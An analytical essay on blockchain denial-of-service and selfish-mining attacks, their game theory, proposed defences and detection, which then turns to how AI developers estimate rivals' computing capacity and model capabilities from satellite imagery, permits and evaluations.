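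The miners as a group would be better off if everyone ignored the header, but each would have a reason to pay attention to it. Take an attacker with 20 percent of the hash power, eight miners with 10 percent each, and γ = 1/2. Without an attack, each miner's return is $1.47 for every dollar of its usual electricity bill, a profit of 47 cents. If all eight ignore the headers during an attack, each makes 32 cents. If one miner switches off whenever a header is out while the other seven keep mining, it makes 38 cents, because it avoids paying for the blocks most likely to be wasted. If all eight switch off, they make nothing, and a lone miner who then continued would lose 8 cents on the dollar. Mirkin and colleagues describe this as a tragedy of the commons.

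Miners have a third option besides stopping or mining on the public chain. A new block only needs to refer to the previous block's hash, so a miner can build on the header alone and hope that the full block follows. Some miners do this routinely to save the short time it takes to receive and check a new block.

The attacker defeats this by abandoning its hidden block as soon as anyone extends it and returning to mining on the public chain. It never publishes the hidden block's contents, so the block built on top is worthless. To notice the extension in time, the attacker can join the large pools as an ordinary member. For the miner, building on the header then costs as much as mining on the public chain and brings in strictly less. If all miners are rational and know this about each other, none of them will build on the header, and the borderline is the same as before. This conclusion is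 slightly weaker than the original because it depends on miners' beliefs about each other's rationality.

An attacker that fails to notice the extension does even more harm to miners who stay on the public chain. When one of them finds a block, the attacker releases its own block, the miner who extended it releases the extension, and the public block loses to the two-block branch.

### Proposed defences

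The simplest defence is a boycott. Mirkin and colleagues suggest that miners treat a block as suspect if its contents arrive more than a minute or so after its header, and support the other block in the race. A perfect boycott would reduce γ to 0. In the running example, the borderline would drop from 1.60 to 1.14, which would keep miners with comfortable margins mining but not those close to breaking even. The boycott fails if the attacker proved its claim with a deposit or a zero-knowledge proof, because miners then can't recognise the attacker's block.

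Paying miners for blocks that lose a race works better. Ethereum did this when it still used mining, and Mirkin and colleagues consider the attack ineffective there. If losing blocks earned three quarters of the usual reward, the borderline in the example would be 1.10 even at γ = 1/2. Mirkin and colleagues warn that an attacker might get around such payments by publishing two headers in a row, because Ethereum compensated only blocks attached directly to the main chain.

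Habib and Manik (2023), in *A technique to avoid Blockchain Denial of Service (BDoS) and Selfish Mining*, propose a deadline. If no full block has appeared within the usual interval plus an allowance for delays, the system adds an empty dummy block to the public chain, and any hidden block becomes worthless. A shutdown could then last only minutes at a time. An honest miner who hasn't found a block by the deadline would lose no progress, although Habib and Manik worry otherwise, because past attempts don't make the next one more likely to succeed. The difficulty is agreeing on whether a block met the deadline. Blocks reach different computers at different times, and Bitcoin has no central clock to show whether a block released at the last second was late. With a limit of eleven minutes, about a third of all intervals would pass without a block even with every miner at work, so such disputes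 would be common.

### The Bitcoin estimate of March 2020

Mirkin and colleagues got their figure of 21 percent by putting Bitcoin's numbers into the borderline formula. They calculated the return of $1.47 from Bitcoin's difficulty and price and the efficiency of the best mining machine available at the time, adding 15 percent to the electricity bill for cooling and other running costs. They set γ at 1/2 and assumed the largest miner had 20 percent of the hash power. They used the largest miner because an attacker who can stop it can also stop equally profitable smaller ones.

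The attacker in this estimate adds new machines to the network, which reduces every other miner's share. The largest miner's share falls from 20 percent to about 16 percent, and the formula gives a borderline of about 1.47 for an attacker with 21 percent. If the largest miner still had 20 percent after the attacker's arrival, the attacker would need about 26 percent.

The price of electricity matters much more.

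| Electricity price per kWh | Return per dollar on 13 March 2020 | Lowest share needed before May 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 cents | 1.47 | 21% |
| 5 cents | 1.18 | 7.7% |
| 6 cents | 0.98 | under 1% |

The shares in the table come from Mirkin and colleagues. The second and third returns are calculated from the first by dividing by the higher price. At six cents, even the best machine was losing money that day, so a rational miner would have switched off even without an attack.

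The 21 percent was also the lowest value in the record for a return of four cents, chosen on the reasoning that an attacker can pick which day to attack. On 11 May 2020, the payment of new coins per block halved, which immediately halved the return. From then until 5 June, the share needed ranged from 24 to 34 percent. The Block's *A newly-described 'blockchain denial of service' attack could convince miners to stop* (2020) gave the 21 percent in its opening summary without the date or return it applied to.

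The attack would have been cheap to run but expensive to prepare. Mirkin and colleagues put the attacker's running costs at under $1 million a day, falling to zero once everyone stopped mining. To hold 21 percent of the enlarged network, however, the attacker would have had to add machines equal to about 27 percent of the old one. That is roughly 640,000 of the most advanced machines, which would have cost about $1.4 billion at the prices the paper cites. A conventional majority attack requires matching the entire network, which would have cost $5 billion in machines and $5.2 million a day to run.

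The estimate depends on whether a pool or its members decide when to stop mining. The largest "miner" is a pool, whose members own the machines and pay for the power. If each member decides for itself, it acts as a very small miner, with a borderline of at least 2 at γ = 1/2, whatever the attacker's size. With a return of 1.47, such miners would all have stopped at the first header from an attacker of any size. A pool that pays its members for their work whether or not its blocks survive would prevent this, because the pool then bears the risk and makes the decision.

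The other assumption is that difficulty stays fixed. Mirkin and colleagues justify it by noting that an attack can come long before the next adjustment. But they also treat the game as lasting forever, and over a long period a large miner could force an adjustment by itself. The earlier miner with 10 percent of the hash power faces a 20 percent attacker at γ = 1/2 and has a normal return of $1.47. If it mines on alone through every standstill, the chain grows by 6 blocks instead of 16 every 160 minutes, and the 2,016 blocks between adjustments take 37 days. Over that time the miner loses about as much as it normally spends on electricity in three days. Difficulty then falls by 62.5 percent, the return rises to $3.92, and every miner has a reason to come back. The miner's profit over the following week, before difficulty rises again, would be about five times its loss.

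So a miner of that size has good reason to continue even though it is below the borderline. A miner with 1 percent of the hash power does not, because it would need eight months to reach the adjustment and would lose the cost of about 90 days' electricity by then. The formula predicts well which miners stop in the first days of an attack, but mining would halt permanently only if no large miner were willing to wait for the adjustment.

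### Mining margins since then

Miners' margins have changed a lot since 2020. Miners measure daily revenue per petahash per second of computing power, or 10¹⁵ hashes every second. Hashrate Index's *Why is Bitcoin Mining Hashrate Falling?* put this revenue at about $37 in late 2025. The Block's *Bitcoin miners face breakeven pressure as AI pivot accelerates, CoinShares says* reported that it dropped to between $28 and $30 in the first quarter of 2026. On 6 December 2026, Belov reported $19.04.

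Hashrate Index's *Luxor Hashrate Lookback Series* reports that in December 2025 each megawatt-hour of electricity earned $93 in revenue with the most efficient class of machines, $72 with the middle class and $49 with an older one. A year later, the newer machine in Belov's comparison, which belongs to the most efficient class, earned about $59 per megawatt-hour. The next table converts these revenues into returns, with electricity at five cents per kilowatt-hour and the same 15 percent added for cooling. The last column applies the borderline formula with the other inputs kept at their 2020 values.

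| Date and machines | Return per dollar | Attacker's share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March 2020, best machine | 1.18 | 7.7% |
| December 2025, most efficient class | 1.62 | 28% |
| December 2025, middle class | 1.25 | 11% |
| December 2026, Belov's newer machine | 1.02 | about 1% |

The last row is an illustration, not an estimate for Bitcoin today. Some miners pay less than five cents, and an attacker who wants a complete shutdown has to stop them too. At four cents, the same machine returns about $1.28, and the attacker needs about 12 percent. Still, the same machines went from well protected to nearly defenceless within a year, although neither the protocol nor anybody's hash power changed.

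There is good evidence for one part of the theory, that miners switch off when mining stops being profitable. Hashrate Index linked a drop in difficulty in December 2025 to the shutdown of marginal machines, though in its other article it also blamed winter power prices and a crackdown in some mining regions. Only the model supports the other part, that profitable miners would stop because of a header. None of the papers on the attack describes anyone trying it on a working currency. Real miners may also save less by stopping than the model assumes. A miner whose contract obliges it to pay for power it doesn't use has low avoidable costs, so its return on those costs is high.

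### Attacks that don't need thin margins

In *Mining Power Destruction Attacks in the Presence of Petty-Compliant Mining Pools*, Sarenche, Nikova and Preneel (2025) object mainly that the attack depends on miners' profit margins. They consider it ineffective against miners whose revenue is well above their costs, and they propose an extension that works even if electricity is free.

In the distraction attack, the attacker again announces a hidden block, but also sets an easier puzzle on another blockchain and backs it with a deposit. Whoever solves the puzzle collects a small fee, and the attacker has to publish its block or lose the deposit. Miners can therefore end the standstill without risking a race, which removes the large miner's special reason to continue on the public chain. While miners work on the puzzle, they aren't mining Bitcoin. Difficulty later falls to compensate, and the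 attacker profits from this as a selfish miner does.

Bluffing is also unprofitable here, because an attacker with no block to publish would have to offer miners more for each solution than it could recover through lower difficulty.

In the worked case, the attacker has 40 percent of the hash power and pays 4 percent of a block reward for each solution. If the puzzle is at least five times as easy as Bitcoin's, every other pool prefers it, even if the pool wants an advantage of at least 2 percent before departing from the protocol. The attacker profits as long as the puzzle is less than ten times as easy. But an attacker of that size has little need for this attack, since Eyal and Sirer's strategy would already give it about 53 percent of the rewards at γ = 1/2. More worryingly, the attack leaves no stale blocks, so a difficulty rule that counted them wouldn't help against it, though it would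 make selfish mining unprofitable.

In *SDoS*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2022) combine the shutdown attack with selfish mining, so that the attacker can profit from miners stopping. They find that the attacker needs just over 19.6 percent of the hash power to increase its revenue, even under their least favourable assumption. The attacker does better if miners decide by their current profit than if they consider their profit over the whole game. This is consistent with the borderline formula, in which a miner who looks only at the current block puts no value on ending the standstill, and so stops mining as readily as a very small miner would, however large it is.

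## How beliefs about other miners move the borderline

Against an attacker with 20 percent of the hash power at γ = 1/2, a miner with 10 percent has a borderline return of 1.60 if every other miner has stopped. Mirkin and colleagues use this case to test whether an attacker can halt a currency completely, because no other case gives a lower borderline. But a miner who has just seen a header doesn't know what the others will do. If they all keep mining, its borderline is 2.16, so a miner with a return of 1.80 should stop, though it should keep mining if the others have all stopped.

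### The borderline when others keep mining

Let b be the total hash power of the other miners who keep working on the public chain while a header is out. To keep the formulas short, write

Z(x) = a + x + ax,  g = 1 − (1 − γ)(1 − a).

Here a/Z(m) is the fraction of time in standstill when miners with a total share m work through it, and g is the chance that a block found during a standstill loses its race. Setting the profit from mining through equal to the profit from stopping, as before but with the others at work, gives the general borderline:

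borderline = Z(b + i) / (Z(b + i) − gZ(b)).

When b = 0, this is the formula for a complete shutdown. Mirkin and colleagues calculate both extremes for a miner with 16 percent of the hash power, an attacker with 20 percent, and γ = 1/2. The formula also covers the cases in between. The continuing share (σ) is the fraction of the other rational miners who keep mining.

| Continuing share (σ) | Time in standstill if this miner stops | Time in standstill if it mines | Borderline return |
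|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 51% | 1.44 |
| 25% | 51% | 34% | 1.67 |
| 50% | 34% | 26% | 1.82 |
| 75% | 26% | 21% | 1.93 |
| 100% | 21% | 17% | 2.00 |

The two middle columns show why the borderline rises. A large miner works through a standstill mainly to end it. When nobody else is mining, its work cuts the share of time spent in standstill from 100 percent to about 50 percent. When everyone else is mining, they will end the standstill soon anyway, so its work cuts that share only from 21 to 17 percent.

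Suppose this miner's normal return is $1.75 per dollar. If the others have all stopped, it makes 21 cents on the dollar by mining and nothing by stopping. If they are all mining, it makes 57 cents by joining them and 60 cents by switching off whenever a header is out. At any normal return between $1.44 and $2.00 per dollar, it earns the most by doing the opposite of what the others do.

A very small miner barely changes the length of a standstill, so Z(b + i) and Z(b) are nearly equal. The borderline then becomes 1/((1 − γ)(1 − a)), or 2.5 here, whatever the other miners do. For a miner with 1 percent of the hash power, the borderline still ranges only from 2.30 to 2.46, so beliefs about the others matter mainly to large miners.

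### Who stays on

Each miner who stops during a shutdown attack gives the rest more reason to continue, unlike in a bank run, where each withdrawal gives the remaining depositors more reason to withdraw.

Suppose there are eight miners with 10 percent each, the same attacker, and a return of 1.80. When all eight are mining, each would rather stop. As they leave one by one, the borderline for those who remain falls, reaching 1.77 when two are left. Those two keep mining, and none of the other six wants to come back. The chain then grows at 55 percent of its normal rate.

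The formula doesn't determine which two miners keep mining during standstills, and nobody wants to be one of them, because they make 31 cents on the dollar while the six who switch off make 44. All eight would make 61 cents if they all kept mining. If they all react to the first header at the same moment, each expecting the others to continue, all eight will stop and then find that they should have kept mining.

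Mirkin and colleagues simulated this kind of adjustment with Bitcoin's actual distribution of hash power in March 2020. Each simulated miner knows how much hash power is at work, and miners switch on or off until none wants to change. They also assumed that some loyal miners never stop. If the normal return is 1.75 and loyal miners hold a fifth of the non-attacking hash power, an attacker with 20 percent of all hash power slows the chain by 40 percent. That slowdown means only about 25 percent of all hash power is still at work during standstills. Loyal miners account for 16 of those 25 points, so most of the profit-seeking miners have switched off.

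Loyal miners prevent a complete shutdown, but they make it easier for an attacker to drive out everyone else. In the March 2020 estimate, the attacker needed 21 percent to stop every rational miner, but less than 10 percent if at least a fifth of the non-attacking hash power was loyal. The chain would still have run at about two thirds of its normal speed, but that slowdown might be enough for an attacker who has bet on a fall in the price. The attacker's running cost also falls in the same proportion as the chain's growth, because the attacker's machines are idle during standstills.

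The figure of under 10 percent assumes that each miner knows how many others are loyal. Mirkin and colleagues suggest that an attacker could give miners this information by attacking briefly with enough hash power to drive out every rational miner. Miners could then infer the loyal share from the rate at which blocks were still produced.

### Estimating the continuing share

Without such a demonstration, a miner has to estimate the continuing share for itself. Mirkin and colleagues mention that it could spy on other pools or watch the time between blocks. They don't analyse how well either method would work, but the arithmetic for block times is easy.

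If miners with a total share b are working, a standstill lasts 10/b minutes on average. For the miner with 16 percent, the average is about 16 minutes if the other 64 percent are all working and 31 minutes if half of them are. Standstills vary too much in length for the miner to distinguish the two cases from a single one. An average over ten still has a typical error of about a third, and observing ten takes half a day even when all the others are working.

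It's much easier to tell that everyone has stopped. Suppose the miner switches off at the first header, thinking there is an 80 percent chance that all the others are still mining and a 20 percent chance that they have all stopped. If they were still mining, the chance of an hour without a block would be only about 2 percent. After such an hour, the miner should put the chance that they still are at only 8 percent. Its borderline falls from 1.65 to 1.45, so with a return of 1.60 it should switch its machines back on.

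So a miner who doesn't know what the others are doing has a reason to reconsider during a standstill, because it learns something from every minute that passes.

A miner that is unsure how many others will continue also gets the wrong borderline if it puts its average guess into the formula. If it thinks "all stop" and "all continue" are equally likely, its average guess is 50 percent, which gives a borderline of 1.82. Averaging the profits over the two cases instead gives 1.51. This borderline is lower because stopping by mistake loses much more than mining by mistake. At a return of 1.75, the miner forgoes 21 cents on the dollar if it stops when everyone else has stopped, but less than 3 cents if it mines when everyone else is mining. Uncertainty about the others is therefore a reason for a large miner to keep mining.

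### When there is another currency to mine

So far, a miner's only alternative to mining has been to leave its machines idle. If a second currency uses the same kind of mining, the miner can switch to that instead. Let r be the second currency's normal return divided by the attacked currency's normal return. Mirkin and colleagues compare mining only the attacked currency with mining only the second. A miner that stays during the attack earns a fraction 1 − ga/Z(m) of the attacked currency's normal return, so it should leave if r is greater than that fraction.

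Staying looks best when all the other miners stay too, because standstills are then shortest. Putting m = 1 − a gives the critical ratio

r* = 1 − ga / (1 + a − a²).

Above r*, a miner's best choice is to leave, whatever the others do. With a 20 percent attacker and γ = 1/2, r* is about 0.90, so the attacked currency can be roughly 11 percent more profitable than the other and still lose all its rational miners. The paper states this backwards, as if the attacked currency had to be the less profitable one. The miner's own size does not enter the calculation, since m counts everyone who is mining.

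If the two currencies are equally profitable, r = 1 and the attacker has no threshold to reach, because any attack reduces miners' earnings and they lose nothing by moving to the other currency. Mirkin and colleagues report that the ratio between Bitcoin and Bitcoin Cash, a smaller currency that split off from it, was often within 5 percent of 1. At that ratio, an attacker with 10 percent of the hash power would have enough to make miners move.

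That conclusion holds for the first miners to move, but probably not for all of them. A currency's total payout is fixed once its difficulty has adjusted, so a small currency can't pay most of a large one's miners the old return.

Beliefs also have a different effect here, because when others leave for good, standstills get longer and those who remain earn less. The miner with 16 percent keeps 90 percent of its normal return if everyone stays and 69 percent if it stays alone. When the second currency pays 80 percent as much, the miner should stay if the others stay and leave if they leave. As in a bank run, a rumour that others are leaving could cause miners to leave.

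Instead of leaving for good, a miner could mine the second currency only while a header is out. Mirkin and colleagues don't analyse this option, but their formulas cover it, and the critical ratio is one divided by the general borderline. For the 16 percent miner, that is 0.50 if all the others keep mining and 0.69 if none do. Stopping is equivalent to switching to an alternative that returns exactly one dollar per dollar spent, because an idle machine saves its running cost.

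Believing that the others will leave makes a miner more likely to leave if its move is permanent, but more likely to stay if it can come back when the standstill ends. An AI developer could be in either position, because it can return to a paused training run but can't easily recall chips and staff committed to a new design.

### Joining the attacker's branch

An attacker can also use proof of a hidden block to attract miners. *Partial Selfish Mining for More Profits* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker who reveals nearly all of a new block but withholds a few bytes, including the nonce. Other miners can build on this partial block, although the network won't accept it until the attacker reveals the rest.

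If the attacker or one of the miners who joined it finds the next block, the attacker completes its first block and both blocks enter the chain. If a miner on the public chain finds a block first, the attacker still completes its own, and the two blocks compete, with the joiners already mining on the attacker's branch.

In a shutdown attack, the attacker abandons its hidden block if anyone builds on it, but here the attacker has to convince miners that it won't. It provides a zero-knowledge proof that the complete block exists, and a deposit that goes to the joiner who finds the next block if the attacker fails to reveal the hidden one. Yu and colleagues also suggest hiding so few bytes that a joiner could recover them by trial and error. This seems a weak safeguard for the attacker, because miners on the public chain could recover them too.

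Whether joining pays depends on who else joins. Yu and colleagues argue that a miner can hardly predict this and should assume that it joins alone. Joining then pays if

i < [a + γ(1 − a)] / (1 + γ).

At γ = 0, a miner gains by joining an attacker only if the miner is smaller than the attacker. At γ = 1/2, a miner with up to 40 percent of the hash power gains by joining an attacker with 20 percent.

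Joining alone is the worst case. If others with a total share J also join, then by the same accounting a + J replaces a in the condition, which makes the condition easier to meet whenever γ is below 1. For example, at γ = 0, a miner with 20 percent earns 5 percent less by joining an attacker with 10 percent alone than by staying on the public chain. If others with more than 10 percent also join, the miner earns more by joining. Each new joiner lowers the earnings of all the other miners, but lowers them more for those who stayed out than for those who joined.

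Small miners can therefore decide without predicting what others will do, as in the shutdown attack, but large miners and the attacker need to know. An attacker with 20 percent of the hash power and γ = 1/2 earns 8.75 percent less than it would by honest mining if miners with 10 percent of all hash power join. It breaks even if miners with 40 percent join, which is half of the hash power it doesn't control, and gains 1.25 percent if miners with 50 percent join.

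Yu and colleagues also propose an advanced version, in which the attacker withholds its secrets for longer, as a selfish miner withholds blocks. With this version, at γ = 1/2, an attacker with 10 percent of the mining power earns about 7 percent more than it would by mining honestly if miners with another 30 percent join, but about 9 percent less if only 20 percent join.

### Guessing at a rival's hidden blocks

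In both of these attacks, the attacker proves what it holds, but a selfish miner doesn't, so a rival has to infer the selfish miner's position from the public chain. Bai and colleagues model this with Alice, who chooses her moves strategically; Bob, who follows Eyal and Sirer's strategy; and Henry, who represents all the honest miners.

Alice can see five of the ten quantities that fully describe the game. She knows how many blocks she is hiding, how long the public chain is, and whether it has forked. She can't see how many blocks Bob is hiding, which branch Henry is working on, or who mined each public block. After each step, she uses Bayes' rule to update her probability for each possible state, based on her own move and what she sees next. The model divides time into short slots so that she can act even when nothing has visibly happened, because the right time for her to publish a block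 may be when Bob hides one.

This method lowers her share threshold from 29.44 percent, under Eyal and Sirer's strategy, to about 2 percent when Bob has 34 percent of the hash power and neither miner can hide more than two blocks. It also brings her revenue close to what she would earn if she could see everything.

When Bob is much larger than Alice, her best policy is mostly to mine honestly and, in a fork, to support the branch that contains her own blocks. Bob then wins fewer races, which benefits both Alice and Henry. Alice's advantage over plain honest mining is small, so the 2 percent figure doesn't mean that a tiny miner should start hiding blocks.

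Alice's threshold also depends on how many blocks Bob can hide. When he has 36 percent of the hash power, her threshold is about 8 percent if each of them can hide two blocks, and 21.6 percent if each can hide three.

Alice has to know Bob's strategy and hash power before she starts. Bai and colleagues propose that she estimate his hash power from the proportion of honest blocks that go stale, since in their model each proportion corresponds to exactly one value. If Bob followed a different strategy, the same proportion would correspond to a different value.

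### Placing a spy in the pool

A pool can avoid much of this guesswork by enrolling an undercover member in a rival pool, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) propose in *Insightful Mining Equilibria*. Every task that a pool sends its members contains the hash of the block to build on. If that hash matches no public block, the pool is hiding one, and the undercover member can count the hidden blocks by counting the unmatched hashes. Members of the Monero community watched Qubic's tasks in much the same way.

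The insightful pool, as Zhang and colleagues call it, uses this knowledge to choose between two strategies. If the selfish pool finds the first block of a round, the insightful pool mines honestly and, in any tie, mines on the branch competing with the selfish pool's, to end the selfish pool's lead as soon as possible. If the insightful pool finds the first block, it hides the block and acts much like a selfish miner, except that it can count both opponents' blocks.

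Zhang and colleagues prove that when an insightful pool and a selfish pool have equal hash power, the insightful pool always earns more. In their simulations, the insightful pool can also earn more with less hash power than the selfish pool, and it takes most of the rewards when each pool has over a third of the total hash power.

The paper then considers a game in which every pool can spy on every other and chooses between honest and insightful mining. Honest pools in this game recognise a hidden block when it appears and support the other branch in a tie, so they never help an attacker. If the largest pool has no more than a third of the hash power, honest mining by everyone is an equilibrium. If it has more, it mines insightfully, and the second-largest may do so too. The second-largest needs about 32 percent of the hash power to gain from this when the largest has 40 percent, and about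 30 percent when the largest has 45 percent. However the hash power is divided, there is an equilibrium with at most two insightful pools.

When attackers can't see each other's hidden blocks, Bai and colleagues' threshold falls from 25 percent for a single attacker to about 21 percent for each of two. In Zhang and colleagues' model, where all pools use spies, the threshold for the first attacker is a third. Part of the difference comes from how the models treat ties. Bai and colleagues assume γ = 1/2, while Zhang and colleagues' honest pools in effect reduce γ to 0, which they can do only because they know which block the attacker had hidden.

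The strategy works against pools that are open to new members and send them honest tasks. A pool that suspects a spy can take countermeasures, as Qubic did. A company that runs only its own machines doesn't admit members, so a rival would have to recruit an employee or break into its systems.

### Selfish mining that looks like network delay

Without a spy, the main evidence of selfish mining is the pattern of stale blocks. One accidental fork doesn't make another more likely, but selfish mining produces clusters of stale blocks. An attacker that has just contested two blocks in a row probably has more hidden blocks ready, so it is more likely than usual to contest the next one.

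*Undetectable Selfish Mining* (Bahrani and Weinberg, 2023) constructs a strategy that removes the clusters. The attacker picks a target rate β, the fraction of positions in the chain at which two blocks will compete. Before each position, it calculates the probability P that it will have a block there that it can safely withhold. If it gets such a block, it contests the position with probability β/P and otherwise publishes the block without contesting. The chance of a contest is therefore P × β/P = β at every position, regardless of what happened earlier. The resulting pattern is identical to the one honest miners would produce on a slower network.

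An attacker that loses every tie can still profit from this strategy with 38.2 percent of the hash power, while keeping the apparent rise in network delay as small as it likes. If it accepts a larger rise, it needs only 35.86 percent. Ordinary selfish mining needs a third under the same conditions, so disguising the attack adds only a few percentage points to the threshold.

Disguising the attack sharply reduces its profits. An openly selfish miner with 40 percent of the hash power gets 48.4 percent of the rewards at γ = 0. By Bahrani and Weinberg's lower bound, the same miner using the disguised strategy gets at least 40.04 percent if it contests one position in a hundred. For that minimum to reach about 41.6 percent, it would have to contest 16 in a hundred, roughly ten times the rate of accidental forks that Eyal and Sirer cited for Bitcoin. The pattern would still look like network delay,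 but people would want to know why delays had increased so much.

An observer cannot tell from counts alone, however large, whether a rival is withholding blocks. Withholding and network delay predict the same pattern, so by Bayes' rule, seeing it does not change their relative odds. Background knowledge about the network's speed can still help, as can other kinds of evidence.

Bahrani and Weinberg describe earlier work by other researchers who examined the order of blocks, looking for miners whose blocks followed one another in the chain more often than expected by chance. They found such runs, to varying degrees, in five currencies including Bitcoin. But honest miners could also produce these runs by supporting their own blocks when an accidental fork leaves a tie.

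Timing may also reveal selfish mining. A selfish miner's hidden block is older than the block it competes with, and its timestamp or the payments in it may show this. Bahrani and Weinberg leave timing out of their model, but they think an attacker would find it hard, perhaps impossible, to imitate natural delays in full. However, miners write the timestamps themselves and can easily falsify them, which weakens any test based on timestamps.

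## What AI developers can see of each other

Miners who suspect a rival of withholding blocks can study the blockchain, which lists every accepted block. AI developers have no shared record of each other's work, so they have to infer a rival's position from products, buildings, documents and gossip.

| Channel | What it reveals | When it arrives | Usual error | Cost to fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
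| Public release | What the model can do | After training and testing | Understates the developer's best model | High |
| Test scores and system cards | The developer's own measurements | At release, sometimes earlier | Overstates ability | Low |
| Data centres and chip purchases | Computing capacity | One to four years before full operation | Misses sites, doesn't show their use | Very high |
| Permits and company accounts | Planned power, spending | Before construction, or yearly | Plans go out of date | High, because of legal penalties |
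| Papers | Methods the developer chose to share | Often long after first use | Leaves out failures and trade secrets | Moderate |
| Staff moves | Methods and plans | Irregularly | Knowledge goes stale | High |
| Leaks and rumours | Almost anything, including failed runs | Sometimes within days | Either way | Very low |

The last column is based mostly on judgement. None of these channels is as quick and as hard to fake as a block header. A data centre comes closest on cost, but it shows only what a developer could train, while a header proves that the work is finished.

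### Computing capacity

A large data centre is hard to hide. AI chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment usually has to be outside the buildings or on their roofs, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, uses satellite images, permits and company statements to estimate the capacity of 96 sites.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the calculation. Analysts identify the cooling units, count them, and work out how much power the computers can draw:

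computer power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead.

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. The analysts then infer which chips the owner was buying shortly before the building opened:

number of chips = computer power / (power per chip × server and site overheads).

To compare different chips, they convert the result into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match its speed.

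An estimate based on seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha came to 210.5 megawatts, within one percent of the capacity in a permit. Most estimates are rougher. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It once estimated an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another.

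Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, applied the method to one of China's largest AI sites. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips. Coloured smears on the cooling fans in some pictures showed that the fans were turning, and they concluded that three of the four buildings were in use. They estimated from Huawei's chip sales, assuming four months between sale and use, that the site was running about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

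That gives Horinger about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, a site in Tennessee that belongs to the developer SpaceXAI, has about 1.1 million, so Horinger has roughly 7 percent of its capacity. If the figure for Colossus 2 is right, even the top of Horinger's range is only 13 percent of it, so Colossus 2 is clearly larger despite the fourfold uncertainty about Horinger. Comparing power alone would overstate Horinger's relative capacity, because its computers can draw 18 percent as much power as those at Colossus 2 but its Huawei chips do much less computation per watt.

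This kind of evidence appears well before a site opens. According to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), sites take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists another building that was under construction in August 2026 and should open in February 2028. Any competitor can read these estimates for free. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, also sells its own satellite-based tracking to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

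Faking capacity would be expensive. Epoch AI puts the cost of a data centre at $12 billion per gigawatt for land, buildings and utilities, plus $26 billion for servers and networking. An empty decoy with Horinger's present power would need only the first part, which would come to about $2 billion. Hiding capacity is easier. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious cooling fans, and many sites under 100 megawatts escape notice. Epoch AI thinks its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent range from 30 to 79 percent. A developer who adds up a rival's known sites will therefore tend to underestimate the rival's capacity.

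The picture is worse for China as a whole. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, report that published estimates of the country's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. They put it at over 24 gigawatts after tracking more than 1,000 facilities. (They were introducing SemiAnalysis's data on China, so they had a commercial reason to stress how bad the other estimates are.)

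Estimates also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the world's largest AI site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace it grows by a factor of 1.4 in about three and a half months, so relying on an estimate that old can be as bad as a fairly large error in the estimation method.

### Who is using the chips

AI developers sometimes rent data centers from competitors, so an observer who knows a building's capacity may still not know whose models it trains. Epoch AI lists Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as the user of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1, and lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding-tool company Cursor as users of Colossus 2. An observer who credited all of Colossus 2 to its owner would overestimate SpaceXAI's computing capacity and underestimate Anthropic's. The agreements dividing such sites are often secret, although a landlord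 that also develops AI presumably knows how much capacity its competitor rents.

Legal documents supply some of the missing information. American data centres normally need air-quality permits for their backup diesel generators, and the permits list the number and size of the generators, which often indicates the site's peak power. Applications may also include blueprints and the owner's name. In China, a local government announced that an official filing for one of the Horinger buildings had been completed around 23 September 2026. Epoch AI added three months for installing the servers and predicted that the building would open in December.

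Company accounts are less specific. They can show that a developer is spending more on computing, but that money could pay for one huge training run, thousands of small experiments, or answering customers' questions. Coverage is also patchy. Everlyn and colleagues point out that China's biggest data-centre tenant doesn't file the annual report that American regulators require of listed companies.

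### What a model can do

A public release is the most reliable evidence of a developer's ability, because rivals can buy access to the model and run their own tests. But the release comes after the model is finished, and the developer may have trained a better one since, so the tests give only a lower limit on the developer's current ability.

Outside evaluators add a further delay. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, publishes a widely used measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes to do it, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers public models and warns that a measurement may come some time after release or not at all.

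The scores can err in either direction. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that 97 of the 170 tasks in METR's suite come from a set in which about 34 percent have public solutions. Models have almost certainly seen some of those solutions in training, which would inflate their scores, though nobody has established how many of the 97 are affected. METR now uses a larger suite.

A LessWrong post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, raises a different problem, which is that METR has few long tasks for testing the strongest models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 98 percent of the tasks that take a person under four minutes and 94 percent of those that take between 16 minutes and about an hour. METR needs harder tasks to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Because it has few of them, its measure is imprecise for the strongest models, the ones for which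 a competitor most needs it.

Developers have the same difficulty with their own models. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace the company's entry-level researchers. The model had reached the top of the scale on most tests of autonomy, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In its summary of the review, METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its size and framing. If 16 randomly chosen employees split evenly on a question, the share of all staff on either side could plausibly be anywhere from 28 to 72 percent. A rival who reads such a report can hardly get a more precise estimate from it than the developer had.

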